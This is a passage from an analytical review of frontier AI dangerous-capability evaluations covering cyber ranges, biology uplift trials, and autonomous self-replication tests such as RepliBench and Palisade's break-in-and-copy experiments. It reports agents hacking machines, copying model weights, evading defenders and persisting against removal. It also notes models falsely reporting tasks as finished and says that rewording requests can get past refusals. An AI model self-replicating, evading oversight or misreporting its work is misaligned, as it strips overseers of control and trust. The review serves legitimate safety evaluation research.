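| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 100% | 85% | Average success |
| Atomic: evasion | 52% | 51% | Average success |
| CyScenarioBench | 59% | 27% | Average success |
| FrontierCyber: Easy | 63% | 14% | Challenges solved |
| FrontierCyber: Medium | 30% | 15% | Challenges solved |
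| FrontierCyber: Hard | 39% | 17% | Challenges solved |
| FrontierCyber: Elite | 0% | 0% | Challenges solved |

The headline figures for Astra are 20 of 22 isolated challenges, 59% on the scenarios and 39% on the Hard real systems. The first figure, as noted earlier, counts any challenge that Astra solved at least once. By that standard, Astra solved about the same share of the isolated challenges (91%) and the scenarios (9 of 10), so the headline figures don't establish a steady decline as the tests get more realistic.

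Some of the gap reappears when averages are compared. Astra averages 84% on the Atomic suite, assuming its three parts are the same size, and 59% on the scenarios. Astra can do nearly everything in both suites at least some of the time, but it is less reliable when the stages are joined together. This lower reliability matters most to an attacker who has only one chance.

Difficulty also contributes to the contrast with FrontierCyber. A model may fail to break into a real, up-to-date phone because the phone is well made, regardless of how many stages the attack has. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were only partly right. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's scores rose slightly from Easy to Hard. The 39% is therefore a result for a particular group of targets, not the success rate for hard targets in general.

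Some of the real-system challenges also start partway through an attack. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. But Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, which keeps such code away from the rest of the computer. An ordinary attack would need a second flaw to get past it. On a mobile phone, Astra altered text messages through an app that already had permission to read them. A real attacker would first have to persuade the phone's owner to install such an app.

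Irregular found that Astra could not defeat fully hardened targets, while AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network that Astra defeated every time. The two findings are compatible because they use "hardened" for different kinds of target. Zero Energy follows many of the standard defensive practices for a company network, but an attacker can still combine small weaknesses in several systems. A single well-protected product gives an attacker much less to combine.

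### Attacks without defenders

None of the three AISI ranges had defenders watching for intruders and responding to them. Few studies have compared the same network with and without defenders, so the size of their effect is uncertain, but several kinds of evidence suggest it could be large.

Evasion was Astra's weakest of the three areas in the Atomic suite, and the only one with almost no improvement over Sol. Astra's success on the long scenarios was more than double Sol's. An undefended range tests the skills that improved quickly but doesn't test evasion, so it probably overstates how much more dangerous Astra is than Sol to a well-monitored company. However, the evasion figures come from only part of a 22-challenge suite.

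*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests a stage that most evaluations never reach. The agent begins on a machine that it has already compromised and must keep its access while the evaluators disrupt the machine. Five leading agents succeeded on 27.6% to 44.8% of the 203 core tasks. On additional tasks with active defences, their success rates were 5.5% to 13.3%. The defended tasks may also have been harder in other ways, so the defences may not explain the whole drop.

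Results from the networks in *AgentCyberRange* are more mixed. Some of these networks have antivirus software, some have honeypots (false targets that alert the defenders when touched), and some have an AI agent that acts as a defender and responds to suspicious activity. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, agents often rewrote the file and quickly regained access. But they also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that simple automatic blocking often fails against such agents, but that the agents still struggle to avoid detection. If so, Zero Energy left out the kind of defence that agents handle worst, since the automatic blocking it included is the kind they handle best.

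Human attackers also face very different defenders from one organisation to the next. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recently had its testers attack a government services body and a water company at the same time, using the same methods, and they got into both. At the water company, staff caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines after 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the government body, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). The testers read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed them.

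Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the water company shut down the team's attempts to go further. IntelFusions reports that the team still took over the Windows domain at both organisations. Both accounts can be true if the staff stopped individual attempts without ending the exercise. A test network with no defenders is therefore a better model of the government body than of the water company, though even good defenders may only delay an attacker who can try again.

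Defenders would also make speed matter much more. Suppose that in every hour of an attack there is a 5% chance that someone notices and stops it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would then go undetected 45% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours only 11% of the time, even though both models have a perfect score in Zero Energy. This calculation assumes that the two models are equally likely to be noticed in any given hour, which nobody has measured. A model that works faster may well set off more alarms per hour.

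## Biology: written tests scored by stage and trials in the laboratory

A cyber range lets a model attempt most of an attack without hurting anyone. Biology has no equivalent, so evaluators either have experts grade written plans or have people do laboratory work with harmless materials. Most of these studies measure uplift, so the results depend on the resources the comparison group had as well as on the model.

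### Phases and whole plans

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which 50 biologists and 50 students answered written questions on five phases of a weapons project, from first idea to release. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Experts graded the accuracy of each answer out of 10. On average, GPT-4 raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.

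OpenAI reported that neither gain was statistically significant, but this result depended on how it had divided the task. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some differences by chance, so they usually require stronger evidence for each one. Under the simplest correction, which OpenAI used, ten comparisons (five phases in two groups) would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested total accuracy alone. It also points out that these methods guard against false alarms, whereas missing a real effect is the more serious error in a safety test.

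OpenAI based each phase on a different process and biological agent so that the test would not teach anyone a complete method. The five answers therefore did not form a single plan, and a mistake in one phase could not affect the next.

RAND scored whole plans instead. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, asked 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers and write a complete plan over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models. Specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and again for its operations. RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which gives more weight to the weaker one:

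viability = √(biology × operations)

The plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average (p = 0.64). These figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points lower to 0.8 points higher, so AI could still have provided a modest benefit.

For one pair of teams working on the same scenario, the apparent effect of AI depended on whether an evaluator scored one part of the plan or all of it. The team with AI scored 4.50 for operations and the team without it scored 3.00, so an evaluator who tested only that part would have reported a gain of 1.5 points. But the team with AI scored 1.25 for biology, against 4.25 for the other team, and its whole plan scored 2.37 against 3.57. According to Mouton and colleagues, the team with AI got some of the biology wrong and then based its operations on those mistakes. OpenAI's separate questions could not have revealed errors that carry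 over from one part of a plan to another.

Teams that write a whole plan can also avoid a difficult phase. Another team with AI redesigned its plan to avoid some of the harder biology, and it gained 1.5 points for operations while losing only 0.25 for biology. A test with fixed phases would have made the team answer a question on the biology it avoided.

Scores for separate phases can therefore detect help that a plan score would miss because it makes no difference to the finished plan. Plan scores are also much noisier, since RAND got 12 results from 36 people, while OpenAI got about 500 answers from 100. The studies also differed in that OpenAI's biologists had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while RAND's teams often had to work around refusals. Walsh (2024) argued that both designs were too limited for either finding to be conclusive.

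Even RAND's formula lets a strong part of a plan make up for an unworkable one. On its scale, a 1 means catastrophic flaws make the plan entirely unworkable, but a plan with a 1 for biology and a 9 for operations would still score 3 overall.

### When one error is fatal

AISI's long-form tasks do not allow this kind of compensation. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a test in which a model writes full instructions for a scientific project and other language models grade them against an expert's rubric. The published example is genetically modifying a petunia. For the end-to-end score, from 0 to 10, the grader checks the requirements in order and stops at the first one the answer fails. Instructions that score below 5 lack something essential and would not work.

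A second score gives partial credit for every correct element, wherever it appears. Suppose two answers both get 2 on the first score because they leave out the same component. With that component, one would have scored 3 and the other 8, a difference that only the partial-credit score shows. This difference matters little to a novice, who would fail with either answer, but a trained biologist who spotted the gap could get much further with the one that would have scored 8.

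AISI also varied the starting information. The model worked from memory, searched the web, or received papers that experts had chosen. The papers raised the end-to-end score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 30%. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model in the test, gained little from outside information, and the graders judged 86% of its answers feasible. Hints in cyber tests likewise help a model less when it already does well without them.

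Human experts checked a sample of the answers that the automatic graders had marked "feasible" and downgraded more than 70% of them, often because the graders had accepted a generic component where the rubric required a named one. Graders can also be too harsh, marking down valid methods that the rubric's writers did not foresee. Pencharz and colleagues suggest scoring sub-tasks separately and multiplying the results, but this would require the sub-tasks to be independent.

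Anthropic's trials moved in a similar direction. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early version in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. These ratios can't show whether any plan would work. A plan whose score rises from 20% to 50% of the available points has improved by a factor of 2.5 but may still contain a mistake that would make it fail.

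By April 2026, Anthropic was counting critical failures, meaning errors that would each ruin a whole procedure. It asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task in 16 hours. The 96-point rubric included 18 possible critical failures. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, and the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 over five runs.

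The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. The average number of critical failures fell by a third, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6.

Average failures can fall steadily while the chance of a flawless protocol rises abruptly. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, and people made m of them on average, the chance of making none would be

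P(no critical failure) = (1 − m/18)¹⁸

This gives 0.03% for an average of 6.6 and 0.7% for 4.3. Anthropic regards an average below 1.8 as notable. At 1.8 the formula gives 15%, or about one protocol in seven. In practice some mistakes are probably much harder to avoid than others, so the chance could stay near zero until a model can avoid the hardest ones, and then rise even faster than the formula implies.

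Counting critical failures in a written protocol treats the protocol as final. This can understate the danger, because people in a laboratory notice failures and try again. It can also overstate the danger, because even experts would struggle to carry out a perfect protocol, as Anthropic warns.

Other test results for Mythos Preview were more alarming. On two automated virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. In a third test, each design had to meet two requirements at once. Mythos Preview could meet either one but not reliably both, so scoring the requirements separately would have shown two successes.

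### A trial in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. Their research non-profit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

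The participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that models the work of building a virus. The virus in the trial was a harmless one. These were the success rates:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
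| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents four people with AI and five without. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have more than doubled the chance of finishing or cut it by about three quarters.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, far higher than those they observed. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, though it is fairly good evidence against a fivefold improvement.

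The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance among all participants (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. This second comparison is less reliable because people may have dropped out for reasons related to their progress.

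When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. These results are weaker evidence than 21 separate findings would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. A few extra people who get started can therefore raise the rate at every later step. A statistical model that treats each task as an ordered series of steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

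### Why the gains did not carry through

This is partly because so few people finished the core sequence. Active Site's account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, notes that one or two lucky participants could change that result. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead, at 7.8% to 6.6%. The individual steps had many more successes, so their results were clearer with the same number of participants.

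The tasks were also far from independent. Multiplying each group's success rates on the three core tasks predicts that about 2.0% would finish all three with AI and 1.2% without, a relative improvement of about 60% with AI. Both groups finished at much higher rates than predicted, and the internet group exceeded its prediction by more. Some of the dependence was by design, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. The rest probably arose because able or persistent people did well at everything. AI may have helped additional people pass one task each without helping any one person pass all three.

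Which task AI helped with also matters. AI raised the success rate by 14 percentage points in cell culture, which most people could already do. Fewer than one in five passed either of the other core tasks, so most of the extra people who succeeded at cell culture did not go on to pass the others.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a model that combines evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and the chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, and it assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related. That assumption is reasonable, and a modest benefit seems more likely than the harm suggested by the count of four against five.

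In molecular cloning, the AI group led at every step except the last. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' notebooks for SecureBio and RAND, and report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many people had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. This weakens the earlier impression that clumsy laboratory work was the bottleneck.

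By this count, 27 of the 60 had chosen wrongly in their last attempt, and four more had chosen an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on stage. Twelve of them (41%) did, compared with 21% of the original 56. Recoding one stage nearly doubled the conditional success rate of the next, although nobody's final result changed.

It also made much of the difficulty depend on the advice participants received rather than on their laboratory skill. Choosing the materials required only a computer, and the models often got it wrong. The reanalysis reports that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If better advice had put all 60 people on the right course, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, and virus production would still have stopped most of the group. The estimate of 25 is probably too high,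 because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

### Other evidence from 2026

Written and computer-based tests continued to show much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave eight sets of questions and computer tasks to 57 novices. Ten had no scientific background and worked on the questions over two months. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, did the longer computer tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Novices with AI were less accurate than the models alone, which suggests that they did not make full use of the models.

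A correct answer completes the task in these written tests, but laboratory work also requires many other things to go right. Laboratory trials before Active Site's were too small to show how much AI helps with that work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists an Anthropic trial with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with two groups of five, whose results somewhat favoured the AI group. With groups of five, even four successes in one group and one in the other would not be a statistically significant difference.

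Agents can now do some of the work that a novice would find hard. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks that combine biology with software, including writing instructions for laboratory robots. Every agent did better than the median human expert on all three. In three experiments, a robot following instructions from OpenAI's o4-mini-high produced the intended DNA. For someone with access to such a robot, a lack of manual skill may matter less than it did for Active Site's participants. But the robot is then part of the starting condition, and a novice at home doesn't have one.

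Laboratory work also requires deciding what to do after a disappointing result, which a written protocol does not test. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. Agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge.

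A user experienced enough to supply that sentence would get much more from the model than one would expect from the 41% score. The score may also be too low because the criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, and another choice might have worked just as well.

A test that gives a model clean images can inflate its score, because part of the interpretation has already been done. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built them because many existing tests use images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the ambiguity of daily lab work.

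The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a small trial that used a different comparison group. Novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans against 14 indicators in sequence, and nobody tested them in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, and it would be safer to call the result inconclusive, because the sample was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and the differences were not significant.

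### What the trials took for granted

Active Site's results apply to people who start under the same conditions as its participants. The table shows how the main conditions probably bias an estimate of what a real attacker could do.

| Starting condition | Likely bias | Attacker most affected |
|---|---|---|
| An equipped laboratory and a stock of materials | Success overstated | A novice with no laboratory |
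| Safety training and four hours of training in AI use | Success slightly overstated | A novice working alone |
| Stated goals, with laboratory staff checking results | Success overstated | Someone working in secret |
| A harmless virus and simplified tasks | Success overstated | Anyone attempting something harder |
| 156 hours at most, and no outside advice | Success understated | A patient or well-connected group |
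| AI models from mid-2025 | Uplift probably understated | Anyone using a current model |
| Safety classifiers switched off | Uplift overstated | An ordinary customer of a protected service |

The first condition makes little difference to someone who already works in a suitable laboratory, and the last is realistic for someone using a freely downloadable or stolen model. The trial therefore most closely resembles the situation of a beginner who has access to a laboratory but no expert to ask.

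Active Site also started the core tasks separately. It gave participants the DNA they needed for virus production, so they did not have to rely on what they had made in the cloning task. The core tasks were therefore stage tests that used something like a golden solution. The 5.2% and 6.6% are the shares of participants who passed all of these tests. Hong and colleagues caution that nobody carried out the complete workflow. In a real project, poor work at one stage would damage the next, so the true rates would probably be lower for both groups.

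Conditions that make success easier for everyone don't necessarily exaggerate uplift. Let R stand for the factor by which AI multiplies the conditional success rate of a phase. For a project that consists of obtaining materials, laboratory work and release,

R(project) = R(materials) × R(laboratory) × R(release)

The trial estimates only the middle factor, so the relative uplift it measures equals that for the whole project only if AI makes no difference to the other two phases. If AI also helps people obtain materials, the trial understates its effect. The absolute increase in risk depends on how likely attackers are to succeed in the other phases. Suppose AI raises laboratory success from 5% to 7%, but only one attacker in ten can get the materials and succeed at release. The chance of completing the project then rises from 0.5% to 0.7%.

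Forecasters seem to expect uplift in the laboratory to raise the risk of an outbreak by a smaller factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

How the participants used AI was also a starting condition. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped. An attacker who learned to use the models well, or had software built for the purpose, could get more from them.

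It is hard to finish a trial of this kind before newer models come out. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the study, wrote for METR (2026) that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He recommends regular trials, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the cheaper tests still predict what people can do. He also says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

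Measured uplift depends as much on the baseline as on the model. Active Site had to block AI summaries in search engines to keep its internet group free of AI, and few people still work that way. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, so its estimates include all the danger AI has added since then. Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3 measures only what the release of one more model would add. A model could therefore score high on Anthropic's measure and zero on Reflection's.

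The largest gap concerns people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. OpenAI's early trial is consistent with this, since its biologists gained more than its students, but the biologists also had the version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. According to a review by MCNAIR, Anthropic already assumes that several of its models can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and now concentrates on whether they can replace or speed up experts. Righetti expects trials with experts to be substantially harder, because it is difficult to recruit teams of experts and to define success at original research.

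## Tests of autonomous replication and long independent work

Tests of autonomous replication examine what a model could do on its own, whereas in the biology trials a model advised a person who did the work. The fear is that a model could obtain money or computing power, copy itself to new machines and keep the copies running, so that switching off any one computer would not stop it. Evaluators can't safely let a model try this on the open internet, so they have tested the parts separately or had models attempt a shortened version of the whole process.

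### The 2023 pilot

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at ARC Evals (later METR) defined autonomous replication and adaptation in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). A system has this capability to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails.

Kinniment and colleagues' definition of autonomous replication doesn't require the model to steal its own weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, because someone else might already have leaked or stolen them. That assumption is reasonable for a model that anyone can download, but for one kept on a developer's guarded servers, leaving out the theft may remove the hardest stage.

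The pilot had 12 tasks, from finding a password in a set of files to tricking a real student, who had consented, into giving up a university login. The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and each agent tried each task once. They usually supplied any cloud account, phone service, email address or debit card that a task needed. The agents often failed to open accounts by themselves, so if every task had begun with opening one, most scores would have reflected that single obstacle. Supplying accounts revealed more about the later skills, but the scores then didn't show how often an agent would have been stopped at that first step. The researchers also overrode refusals.

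The agents completed their task in 9 of the 48 runs, all on four simple tasks. None of the agents finished setting up a Bitcoin wallet or got an open model working on a rented server. In the most ambitious run, an agent took more than a hundred actions trying to deceive a student, but early on it researched a different person with the same name and based its message on that person. A test of only the later steps, starting from a correct profile, would have removed that mistake.

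Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they considered easier than replication, so the agents' failures were good evidence that they could not replicate. Even passing all 12 tasks would not have shown that an agent could replicate. The failures applied only to the four agents tested, and the researchers warned that the results gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

### RepliBench

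Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tasks, on which Phuong and colleagues tried the milestone method, followed in 2024. A year later, AISI's *RepliBench* decomposed autonomous replication more systematically. AISI used a form of fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from a failure to the events that would have to occur first. It identified four components: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping hold of those machines while staying out of human control (persistence). AISI divided these into 20 families of tasks, simulating outside services such as payment companies where possible.

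The best of the seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each. Models did well on tasks with a clear interface, such as renting a server or sending cryptocurrency. They did badly at setting up copies that would keep running and at getting weights past realistic security. All seven models failed a simulated identity check like those banks use.

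These scores are pass@10 rates (at least one success in ten attempts). A pass@10 of 50% is compatible with very different success rates on a single attempt. If all the tasks in a family are equally hard for the model, it implies

1 − 0.5^(1/10) = 6.7%

per attempt. If the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, the rate per attempt is 50%. Imagine a chain of four independent components, each with a pass@10 of 50%. A single run through all four would succeed between once in 16 tries (0.5⁴) and once in about 50,000 (0.067⁴).

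Ten attempts are a fair allowance for renting a server, where a failure does little harm, but a generous one for taking weights out of a guarded system, where the first failure may alert the security staff. A model also has to identify which attempt worked. AISI saw models report that they had finished tasks when they had done nothing, and an agent that relied on its own false report would carry on without what it needed.

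The identity check blocks only the routes that go through ordinary banks. The same models could handle cryptocurrency, and a human accomplice could pass the check for them. If the check were unavoidable, the chance of completing the chain would be zero, whatever the other scores. Because there are ways around it, failing it is weaker evidence against a model's ability to replicate than it seems.

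AISI said that a model unable to perform all these tasks probably could not replicate, under the account of replication it was using, and that a model able to perform every task might still fail to replicate. The first inference depends on replication requiring every task on the list. A model that broke into other people's computers, for instance, would need neither money nor an identity check.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on 11 of the 20 task families rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The models were still strongest at the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and weakest at the later ones (installing copies and keeping access). An average across families can therefore rise a lot while scores on the weakest stage barely change. AISI concluded in December 2025 that the models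 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because its tasks were simplified and a real attempt would have to go undetected throughout.

### A shorter version of the whole task

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University meanwhile reached a much more alarming conclusion in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They told two open models to create a running copy of themselves on the same machine. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 5 of 10. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen and from 19% to 81% for Llama.

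The researchers supplied the weights, the agent's code, and a machine powerful enough to run two copies. The model had to identify its own components, copy the files, start the copy and check that it responded. This sometimes took more than 30 steps, and in one failed trial the model shut down its own server while trying to fix a conflict. But the model did not have to obtain money, break into a system or get past security, and the copy did not have to survive any attempt to remove it.

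A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), extended the test to 32 systems. The target was now a separate simulated machine with only basic software, and the model had to log in and install whatever was missing. *ANCHOR* cites this paper's count of 11 successful systems, including one that succeeded in only one of its ten trials. A system with a true success rate of 10% would fail all ten trials 35% of the time, so some of the other 21 may also have had the ability.

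Pan and colleagues contrasted their results with reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose stronger models had completed few of the separate tasks related to replication. One likely reason the weaker models in the Fudan study could complete the whole replication task is that it was shorter than the chain the companies' tasks came from, and easier than some of those tasks. The Fudan researchers had also built different supporting software, and thought the companies had published too little about theirs for anyone to reproduce the tests.

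The same difference helps to reconcile Fudan's results with RepliBench, where installing copies was one of the models' weak areas. The models AISI tested struggled to build lasting deployments from scratch, whereas a Fudan trial counted as a success once the copy was running and answering. The Fudan systems' behavior can fairly be called "self-replication", but it is weak evidence about whether they could have spread.

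### Breaking in before copying

In May 2026, Palisade Research added the step of breaking into the target machine. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had each agent attack a second machine through a vulnerable web application, find login credentials, copy a model to that machine and start it. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The table shows the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused.

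| Model | Controlled the machine | Copied the weights | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 56% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33% of runs.

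A test of the break-in alone would have shown no progress across the three Claude models, which all succeeded at or near 100% of the time. Over the same nine months, success on the whole task rose from 6% to 81%. The stage at which most attempts failed also changed. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them, but only 6 of the 26 copies it started responded, so a fourfold improvement at one stage raised the final success rate by only 10 percentage points. With Opus 4.6, 29 of 34 copies responded.

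Some runs failed at the handoff between stages. The open models split the work between two agents, and the first had to break in and then launch the second. With Qwen3.5-122B, the second agent started in only 15 of the 30 runs in which the first had gained control. Testing break-ins and copying separately would have missed this problem. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to agents running out of memory for text or to transfers timing out, which better supporting software might fix.

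GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so counting refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. The lower figure is closer to what an ordinary customer would get on the first try. But refusals were inconsistent, so someone who rewords the request and tries again should do better.

The 81% for Opus 4.6 is its success rate at copying another model, not at self-replication in the strict sense. The open models copied themselves, but Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights, so the researchers gave the Claude and GPT agents the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to copy. Opus 4.6 left behind a weaker model than itself, and any further spread would have depended on Qwen's abilities.

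The researchers also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, and copies of it succeeded in 9% against the second and 6% against the third. Each later test started from a machine saved after an earlier successful run, so the model built on its own work rather than on a golden solution. Multiplying the three rates gives about one chance in 1,000 of completing all three steps with one attempt at each. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed three steps in a row from a single instruction, across rented machines on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This single success shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often it would happen.

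Nothing limits a spreading program to one attempt at each step, however. If a copy attacks m machines before someone shuts it down, and each attack produces a working copy with probability p, the number of copies tends to grow when

m × p > 1

Each copy would have to reach 17 suitable machines at a success rate of 6%, or four at 33%. In its experiments, Palisade measured the success rate, p, on easy targets but did not estimate m, the number of suitable machines each copy reaches. That number depends on how many suitable machines exist, whether the model can find them, and how soon their owners react.

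The evaluators told the agent which machine to attack, gave that machine a graphics processor able to run the model, and stored a usable login in the flawed application. The target had a single easy flaw and no defences. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable processors is probably the main bottleneck in the real world. If so, the starting conditions removed that bottleneck, and the 81% success rate could be far too high an estimate of success outside the test.

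Some of these advantages matter less for newer models. Both Astra models took over AISI's Zero Energy network, a far harder target than Palisade's, in every completed run. Neither model had to find the network or copy itself onto it, so the result is evidence only about the ability to break in.

| Study | Supplied | Left to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues (2023) | Most of the accounts and payment details | 12 separate tasks | 9 of 48 runs completed |
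| AISI, RepliBench | A fresh start for each component, simulated services | 20 families of separate tasks | Best model above 50% on 15 families, with ten attempts |
| Pan and colleagues (2024) | Weights, code, a suitable machine | Copying and starting itself | 9 of 10 and 5 of 10 trials |
| Pan and colleagues (2025) | Weights, code, an accessible second machine | Logging in, installing software, copying and starting itself | 11 of 32 systems |
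| Air and colleagues | Weights, a named and vulnerable machine with suitable hardware | Breaking in, copying and starting a model | 0% to 81% of runs |

In none of the last three tests did the model have to earn money, steal its weights from a developer or keep control of a machine while someone tried to remove it. A criminal could supply the money and the weights by renting a server and downloading an open model. The experts Live Science interviewed for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about models spreading on their own. Palisade's starting conditions are plausible for a criminal, except for the easy targets. A model acting alone would have many more steps to complete, without the explicit instructions that all these agents had.

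### How long a task a model can finish

A model that had to support itself would need to work for weeks without help. The usual evidence on long work comes from METR's time horizon, which has already served here as data on how errors accumulate. What the tasks supply is a separate matter. METR pays skilled people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each AI agent six times per task and fits the curve

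P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. This is the earlier formula for ability and difficulty, with ln t as the difficulty and ln h as the ability.

The tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, with clear instructions, a working environment and a definition of success that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this design is meant to be fair to both people and agents. The person whose time the model is compared against is therefore like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project might finish an eight-hour task much sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

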